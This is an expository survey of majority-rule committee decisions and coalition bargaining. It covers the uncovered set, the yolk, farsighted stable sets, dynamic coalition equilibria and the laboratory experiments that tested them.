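When there is no core, political scientists often use the uncovered set, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980, to predict where a committee will end up. A policy y covers x if y beats x and every policy that beats y also beats x. A majority that looked ahead would then have no reason to replace y with x, because x loses to y and to everything that beats y. The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers. Feld, Grofman and colleagues write in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* that each uncovered policy can defeat every other policy either directly or through one intermediate policy, and that earlier research suggested most reasonable agendas would end in the uncovered set.

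If every member prefers y to x, then y covers x, because any majority that prefers a third policy to y also prefers it to x. In the three-member example, (2, 2) covers (21.6, 21.6). McKelvey's agendas can therefore lead to covered policies.

In an odd-sized committee, the yolk also limits how far the uncovered set can extend. Any policy that beats the centre of the yolk is within 2r of it, where r is the yolk's radius, and every policy within 2r of the centre beats any policy more than 4r away. The centre therefore covers every policy more than 4r away. For Fiorina and Plott's five-member committee without a core, the yolk has a radius of about 7 and its centre is near (45, 64), so the uncovered set lies within about 28 units of that point.

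With an odd number of members, a single core policy under Plott's condition beats every other policy, so it covers them all and the uncovered set is the core. Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello (2018), in *The Uncovered Set and the Core*, corrected a well-known claim that the two coincide for any number of members. They can differ when the number is even. If four ideal points form a square, for instance, the centre is the core, but it ties two votes to two with a policy slightly towards the middle of one side. Because the centre does not beat that policy, it cannot cover it.

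Working out exactly which policies are uncovered is hard because it requires comparing every policy with every other. In *The Uncovered Set and the Limits of Legislative Action*, Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened (2004) developed a simulation that estimates the set's size, shape and location. In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) reexamined most of the existing committee experiments and found that more than 90% of the chosen policies were in the uncovered set.

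The same group also ran new experiments, reported in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008). Committees of five used computers, and groups of 35 used paper. In the small committees, a randomly chosen member had 90 seconds to propose a policy, move to adjourn or pass the turn to someone else. Outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when the members' preferences changed. But committees did not necessarily settle on one policy, and majorities could keep replacing one policy in the set with another.

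Dougherty and colleagues found a weaker pattern. Of their 24 groups without a core, 15 ended in the uncovered set and 7 in the yolk. However, eight of the 24 needed E's consent to stop, and the uncovered set is defined without regard to that power.

### Why committees stay near the centre

One possible explanation, though it cannot be the whole one, is that committees stop before they can move far. In Fiorina and Plott's game without a core, each vote can move the policy at most 14 units further from the centre of the yolk. An agenda-setter would therefore need at least twelve votes to get from the centre to (190, 140), where Dougherty and colleagues started their groups. Most of their groups that could stop without E voted for about that many rounds or fewer, and no single member controlled the proposals. However, the group that continued for 60 rounds stayed mostly near A, and another that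 lasted 98 rounds ended only 12.4 units from the segment between A and E.

Procedures can also create stability. Suppose the three members with the road and school budgets must vote on one budget at a time. The median change is zero for both roads and schools, so (0, 0) stays in place, although members 2 and 3 would both prefer (5, 5). Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast called this kind of result a structure-induced equilibrium. William Riker objected that a committee can also vote on its procedures, and here members 2 and 3 would have a reason to allow joint proposals. Such a rule also cannot explain the experimental results, because members in the experiments could propose any point.

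The uncovered set explains outcomes near the centre by foresight, but its success does not show that members look ahead, because short-sighted voting can produce the same outcomes. Even if members vote only for the closer policy, a policy far from the centre is easy to beat. In the version without a core, a policy 50 units from the centre of the yolk loses to every policy within about 36 units of that centre. If different members make proposals and some proposals are near the centre, short-sighted votes will usually bring the policy back towards it.

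Decisions in the uncovered set are also consistent with a wish to be fair, because a central policy often gives everyone a reasonable payoff. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, separated fairness from the uncovered set in an experiment with committees of five. Covering depends only on how members rank the policies, so an experimenter can change the money each member gets from a policy without changing the uncovered set. The set contained 94% of the decisions when the policies with equal payoffs were inside it, but only 4% when they were outside it. Sauermann concluded that concern for others explains why majority decisions are predictable.

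This is strong evidence that the uncovered set does not predict well when it conflicts with equality. The evidence does not rule out the pull towards the centre when there is no such conflict, or show how much money members would give up for equality if much larger sums were at stake.

Other experiments have also produced results that self-interest cannot easily explain. In Sauermann (2016), *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, committees with fixed preferences made a series of decisions, and their choices drifted away from the core over time. If everyone had voted for the policy that paid them more, each change would have brought the committee's choice closer to the core. In an earlier series of experiments by McKelvey and Ordeshook, in which members could trade votes, fewer than half of the committees chose the core.

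The group that adjourned at (100, 71) described the result as fair. By the payoff formula, A, B, C and D would all have earned more at (39, 68), B by about 450 points and C by about 510, while E would have earned about 160 less. All five members voted for (100, 71), and A, C and E then voted to stop, although A and C could have earned more.

In the group that never left the starting policy, the same concern took a less generous form. E, the first proposer, waited until the 15 minutes had almost run out and then proposed E's own ideal point. A purely selfish majority would have accepted, because the proposal gave A, B and C at least 32 points more than the starting policy. But A, C and D voted against it. A found the idea of letting E win "utterly repulsive", and D called the vote "spite".

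In another group with a core, the policy went from (30, 70) to (51, 87) and then straight back. Only D and E were closer to (51, 87) than to (30, 70), so at least one of A, B and C must have supported a policy that would have paid them less. Since payments depended only on the final policy, that support may have been careless or tactical rather than principled.

Fairness is harder to identify in Fiorina and Plott's original experiment, because members did not know what the others would earn. D and E sometimes asked the rest to move the policy towards them, and members often wrongly assumed that everyone had the same payoff schedule. If A, B and C agreed, they could earn less than D and E, even though the policy was still closer to A, B and C.

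## Dividing the dollar when players look ahead

In every cycle so far, players compare the current division only with the one that would replace it. When players 2 and 3 replace (0.7, 0.3, 0) with (0, 0.7, 0.3), player 2 gains 0.4, but the next vote leaves player 2 with nothing. A player who foresaw this might have kept the 0.3. Voters who look ahead could also refuse some of the steps in McKelvey's agendas for policy committees.

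The effect of foresight is hard to determine because player 2's choice depends on what players 1 and 3 would do next, and their choices depend on what they expect to follow. Theories of farsighted bargaining differ mainly in how they handle this circularity.

### Three equal splits

One old answer is the stable set of three divisions in which two players split the dollar equally, (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). No two players would both gain by moving from one of these to another. At any other division, two players each have less than half, so both would gain by splitting the dollar equally between them.

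Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as an accepted standard of behaviour. Suppose players 1 and 2 have half each, and player 3 offers player 1 the division (0.6, 0, 0.4). Players 2 and 3 would then both have less than half and could move to (0, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves player 1 with nothing. If player 1 expects that response, the offer is not worth taking.

In 1974 Harsanyi pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If a coalition's objection leads out of a stable set, some further objection can overturn it. But this does not deter the coalition if its members prefer the final result to their starting point. They may even have objected in order to bring about that result.

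### Judging a move by where it ends

Harsanyi therefore proposed a form of indirect domination, which Chwe used in 1994 to define a farsighted version of the stable set. An allocation y indirectly dominates x if a sequence of moves leads from x to y and every coalition that moves gets more in y than in the allocation it moves away from. What its members get in between does not matter, so they may accept a temporary loss. (Harsanyi also considered a stricter version in which they must gain immediately as well.)

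In the dollar game, this definition makes the three equal splits unstable. At (0.5, 0.5, 0), player 3 can secure 0 alone, so the usual rule for imputations lets player 3 propose any division in which player 3 gets 0. One such division is (1, 0, 0), which gives player 2's half to player 1. Player 2 now has nothing and joins player 3 in moving to (0, 0.5, 0.5). Players 2 and 3 both end up with more than they had when they moved, so one equal split indirectly dominates another.

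The same trick leads from any division x to any different division y in which at least two players have positive shares. Some player k gets more in y than in x, and another player j also has a positive share in y. Player k first gives the whole dollar to the third player, and then k and j move to y together. Every division except the three corners, where one player has the whole dollar, therefore dominates all the others and forms a stable set by itself. A corner does not form a stable set by itself, because only one player would gain from the last move to it, and no player can secure the dollar alone. Looking ahead thus removes the cycle, but the theory excludes almost no divisions.

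Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, trace such results to the power that the definition gives a coalition over outsiders' payoffs. This power does not affect the core or ordinary stable sets, which depend only on what the objecting coalition gets. But a coalition that plans several moves ahead can impoverish an outsider to recruit them later.

Harsanyi's definition can give strange results even when a game has a large core. Suppose all three players together are worth 6, each pair 3, and a single player 0. Then (1, 1, 4) is a stable set by itself, although players 1 and 2 could get 3 together instead of 2. The equal division (2, 2, 2) belongs to no stable set, even though it gives every pair more than its worth. All three players cannot gain at once when the total is fixed, so the last coalition to move to (2, 2, 2) would have to be smaller, and a pair is worth only 3, less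 than the 4 its members would receive.

### Letting outsiders keep what they have

Ray and Vohra's alternative keeps track of which coalitions have formed as well as what each player gets. It restricts a move in three ways:

- A coalition that loses no members stays together and keeps its payoffs.
- The moving coalition can divide its own worth however it likes.
- When a coalition loses members, a fixed rule divides its new worth among those who remain. Their payoffs all rise, all fall or all stay the same, except that a player who already has nothing cannot lose more.

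Player 3 can no longer break up an equal split between players 1 and 2. If those two have formed a pair, nothing player 3 does alone affects them. If all three are in the grand coalition and player 3 leaves, the other two are still worth 1 together and keep 0.5 each. Neither of them would gain by moving to another equal split. At any other division, two players each have less than half and can move straight to an equal split, so a player who accepts 0.6 should expect to lose it. The three equal splits are therefore a farsighted stable set as well as an ordinary stable set.

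The dollar game is a simple game, in which a coalition either wins a prize of 1 or gets nothing. Similar sets exist in some simple games with unequal players. Suppose player 1 has two votes, players 2, 3 and 4 have one each, and it takes three votes to win. Assign player 1 a share of 2/3 and each of the others a share of 1/3. The shares of player 1 and any one partner then add up to 1, as do those of players 2, 3 and 4. The four divisions in which one of these coalitions wins and each member gets their assigned share form a farsighted stable set. Winners cannot gain by moving to another division in the set, and losers have too few votes to change the division by themselves. At any other division, the players who get less than their assigned share have enough votes to win, and some of them can form one of the four coalitions.

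The result is very different if one player has a veto. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. The core is (1, 0, 0), because players 2 and 3 compete to be player 1's partner. Ray and Vohra show that each farsighted stable set instead fixes player 1's share at some c strictly between 0 and 1, and contains every division of the rest between players 2 and 3.

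Suppose c is 0.6 and the current division is (1, 0, 0). Players 2 and 3 leave together, which leaves everyone with nothing, and all three then agree on (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If player 1 has less than 0.6, player 1 can leave for the same reason. Once player 1 has 0.6, players 2 and 3 cannot both gain from another division with the same c. If one of them leaves alone, player 1 and the remaining partner still have a dollar to divide, so neither loses anything and at least one has no reason to accept a new division. Foresight makes the core allocation (1, 0, 0) unstable, but any value of c between 0 and 1 is equally consistent with the theory.

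These sets disappear if the grand coalition is worth even slightly more than 1. The core then contains allocations that give every smaller coalition more than its worth. Ray and Vohra prove that, in any game, each such allocation is a farsighted stable set by itself, because it indirectly dominates every other payoff allocation.

The four-player game that cycles despite a stable core provides an example. There, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can secure a dollar, and all four players together have two. Suppose all four belong to the grand coalition, and the players left behind by a departure scale their payoffs down in proportion. The following moves leave the cycle:

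(0.7, 0.3, 0, 1) → (0.35, 0.15, 0, 0.5) → (0, 0, 0, 0) → (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2).

Player 3 leaves first, then player 1, and finally all four agree on a new division. Each player who leaves gives up less than the 0.6 they eventually get. Player 4 started with a whole dollar but accepts 0.2 because they would now get nothing otherwise.

The guarantee can fail when the core has no allocation of this kind. In the game where each pair is worth 2 and all three players together are worth 3, the core contains only (1, 1, 1). If players 1 and 2 have formed a pair and get 1 each, neither gains by moving to (1, 1, 1), and player 3 can do nothing alone. So (1, 1, 1) is not a farsighted stable set by itself.

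### Expectations that contradict each other

Indirect domination requires a coalition to gain from its move, but the coalition might gain more from a different one. Another coalition might also intervene first. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, look for conditions under which farsighted stable sets survive both problems. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma on which Ray and Vohra's main theorem relied. The lemma holds if one adds the condition that, when players' partners leave, how those left behind regroup and what they get do not depend on what players outside their old coalition had before.

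Chwe's more cautious concept, the largest consistent set, has a related problem. An outcome can belong to this set if every coalition that might leave it has some later outcome to fear, but different coalitions may fear different outcomes. *Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (Konishi and Ray, 2003) illustrates this with three players who start at (2, 2, 2). Either players 1 and 2 together or player 3 alone can move to (0, 0, 0). From there, player 2 would choose (6, 6, 0), while players 1 and 3 would choose (1, 0, 6).

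Players 1 and 2 might stay at (2, 2, 2) because they expect players 1 and 3 to move next. Player 3 might stay because player 2 could move next. These fears cannot both be fully justified. If player 2 moves next with probability p, players 1 and 2 both gain from leaving when p is above 1/3, and player 3 gains from leaving when p is below 2/3. At least one player therefore wants to leave whatever p is, yet (2, 2, 2) belongs to the largest consistent set.

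In *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, Dutta and Vohra (2015) build expectations about the next move into the definition of farsighted stability. Konishi and Ray instead describe the whole process, including the payoffs players receive along the way.

### When the cycle is an equilibrium

In Konishi and Ray's model, players receive a payoff in every period and discount future payoffs by a factor δ between 0 and 1 per period. The process specifies the probability of each move from each state, and all players know these probabilities. In equilibrium, a coalition moves only if no member would do better by staying for another period and no other move would make all its members better off. If some coalition can strictly gain by moving, the state must change. An equilibrium exists whenever the number of states is finite.

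If players are patient and an equilibrium process always ends at the same state, that state must be in the core, meaning that no coalition has a strict objection to it. Conversely, any state to which no coalition has even a weak objection can be the only end point of an equilibrium process without random moves.

Farsighted players may reach the core for different reasons than short-sighted ones. In one of Konishi and Ray's examples, three players get 2 each if they all cooperate. Players 1 and 2 can get 3 each as a pair, while players 2 and 3 can get 4 and 1 respectively. Other coalitions get nothing. Short-sighted players 1 and 2 would leave together, but a farsighted player 1 expects player 2 to then leave the pair and join player 3. Player 2 can instead leave alone, get nothing for one period, and then join player 3 to get 4 in every later period. This is worthwhile if the discount factor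 δ is above 1/2.

An equilibrium process with more than one end point can also avoid the core. In another example, four players get payoffs of (4, 3, 2, 2) in the grand coalition. Players 2, 3 and 4 could get (4, 3, 4) by leaving, but players 1 and 3 would then form a pair, leaving players 2 and 4 together. Player 2 refuses to leave because this would result in a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The only core outcome pairs players 1 and 4 and gives player 1 a payoff of 3. Player 1 breaks up this pair because the process then leads to the grand coalition, where player 1 gets 4.

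Konishi and Ray also analyse a three-player cycle that has the same form as the one in the dollar game:

(0.7, 0.3, 0) → (0, 0.7, 0.3) → (0.3, 0, 0.7) → (0.7, 0.3, 0).

Only these three divisions are possible, and at each one only the pair responsible for the next step in the cycle can move. At the first division, player 2 can keep 0.3 for another period or join player 3. Joining brings 0.7, then nothing, then 0.3, in a repeating sequence that averages a third of a dollar per period. This is more than 0.3, so even a very patient player 2 prefers to move. The same is true at the other two divisions, so the players keep cycling even though they all know what will happen.

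More equal splits slow the cycle down. Let s be the smaller share in each pair, with s below 1/2. In the only symmetric equilibrium, every pair moves as soon as it can if s is at most 1/(2 + δ). If s is larger, a pair moves in each period with probability

(1 − δ)(1 − 2s) / [δ(3s − 1)].

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and δ = 0.9, the probability of moving is 1/9, so each agreement lasts nine periods on average. At this probability, the player with 0.4 is indifferent between staying and moving. This player would rather keep 0.4 than get an average of a third if the pairs always moved, but would want to move once and keep 0.6 if they never moved. The probability falls towards zero as the players become more patient or the shares approach equality, but no agreement is permanent as long as the shares are unequal.

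### Agreements that depend on the past

Konishi and Ray assume that the next move depends only on the current state. *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2011) drops this assumption and shows that the same cycle can end. In its model, a division takes effect once no coalition objects, and players care only about that final division.

Suppose (0.7, 0.3, 0) is about to take effect. If players 2 and 3 replace it with (0, 0.7, 0.3), the players treat the new division as temporary. Players 1 and 3 then replace it with (0.3, 0, 0.7), which takes effect. Player 2 would end up with nothing instead of 0.3 and so refuses to join the first objection. Players 1 and 3 are willing to punish player 2 because both get more than they would under (0, 0.7, 0.3). If someone objects to (0.3, 0, 0.7), the same rule applies.

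So the same division can be final or temporary, depending on how the players reached it. Any of the three divisions can take effect immediately, and the cycle remains only as a threat. Vartiainen proves that such an equilibrium, in which objections always end, exists whenever the number of outcomes is finite.

*One-deviation principle and dynamic voting* (Vartiainen, 2012) extends the result to majority votes over infinitely many outcomes, including all divisions of a dollar. The players need to remember which proposals have passed, but not who voted for them. A set of outcomes can take effect under such a rule if, for each outcome x in the set and each alternative y, the set contains an outcome z such that no majority prefers y to z and no majority prefers z to x.

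This condition rules out some outcomes. Suppose a majority prefers x to w and another majority prefers y to w, while y is the only alternative that a majority prefers to x. If w were about to take effect, a majority could propose x. The vote would then end at x or y, each of which a majority prefers to w, so w cannot last.

In the dollar game, however, the condition doesn't rule out any division, even (1, 0, 0). If players 2 and 3 replace it with (0, 0.5, 0.5), players 1 and 2 can respond with (0.4, 0.6, 0). Player 3 ends up with nothing, and so has no reason to support the first change. More generally, suppose two players gain by replacing x with y. A response can give one of them the same amount as in x, the outsider the same amount as in y, and the rest to the other player. Only one player then does better than in x, and only one would prefer to stay at y. Memory ends the cycle, but it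 can end at any division.

When players have no memory, the final outcomes must form a stable set, under a definition that treats ties more leniently. The three equal splits between two players form such a set. The players can stop at any of these splits and, from any other division, move to an equal split between two players who each have less than half.

### An experiment with agreements that stay open

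Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, let people divide money by majority while leaving every agreement open to change. The 72 participants in Vienna played 20 rounds in groups of three, which were reshuffled between rounds. They could not talk and did not know who else was in their group. Each saw a triangle of circles on a screen, each representing a division of 12 points. Anyone could click on any circle at any time. At the end of each second, if at least two members had chosen the same circle, the group received 12 points, divided as that circle showed.

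A round ended after 30 seconds of payments. When no two players agreed, the game in effect paused, so breaking an agreement did not reduce the total available. One randomly chosen round counted for real money, with €36 to divide among the three players. Because groups could not settle permanently, Tremewan and Vanberg measured how much time groups spent at each type of division and how long each agreement lasted.

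| Division of 12 points | Share of time, rounds 1–10 | Share of time, rounds 11–20 | Average duration, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–4–4 | 21% | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6–6–0 | 21% | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal split between two players | 25% | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal split among three players | 33% | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

As participants gained experience, they left one player out more often. In the last ten rounds, groups spent two thirds of the time at divisions that gave someone nothing. Equal splits between two players were common, consistent with the three-point stable set, but they were not stable. A group at such a split had only a 52% chance of still being there one second later.

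When groups left an equal split between two players, 58% of the moves led to an agreement between the excluded player and one of the other two. In about half of these agreements, the player who switched received more than 6 points. A farsighted player should refuse such an offer if the equal split would otherwise last. When groups left an unequal split between two players, the excluded player most often joined the one with the smaller share, as in the cycle of majority votes.

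Most individual choices also fit the short-sighted account. In the last ten rounds, 87% of proposals and 78% of acceptances gave the player making them at least as many points per second as the previous agreement. But this does not prove that players ignored the future. Tremewan and Vanberg used the observed moves to estimate what each division would earn a player over the following seconds. They found that taking more points immediately was almost always best in the longer run too, except that a player with 10 points could expect to do slightly better over time than one with 11.

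The threat behind the three equal splits works only if a player who stays with a partner can expect to keep half. Here the partner might leave within a second or two, so foresight may have given players little reason to refuse a better offer.

The persistence of 4–4–4 is harder to explain by short-sighted self-interest, because any two players could immediately have taken 6 each. The three-point stable set also excludes this division. A farsighted player might still keep it to avoid the risk of being left out, since players who change partners at random can expect only 4 points per second. Fairness is another possible reason. Participants who described themselves as less willing to take risks chose 4–4–4 in a larger share of their clicks, as did those who scored higher on a measure of agreeableness. With only 72 participants, these estimates are imprecise.

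The experiment favours the myopic account of how players moved between divisions, but not of why they stayed at 4–4–4. It was not a strong test of foresight, because each game lasted less than about a minute, leaving players little time to work out a chain of responses.

Players seemed to remember how their partners had behaved. In the first ten rounds, each time a player's partner had turned down a tempting offer, the player became about six percentage points less likely to accept the next one, after allowing for differences between individuals. This effect disappeared in the last ten rounds. In the published version of the paper, Tremewan and Vanberg (2016) conclude that players more often gave up an immediate gain to stay in a coalition that had already proved stable. A model in which the next move depends only on the current division, such as Konishi and Ray's, leaves out this kind of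 loyalty. Vartiainen's model allows the past to matter, but its players stay because they expect to be punished for leaving.
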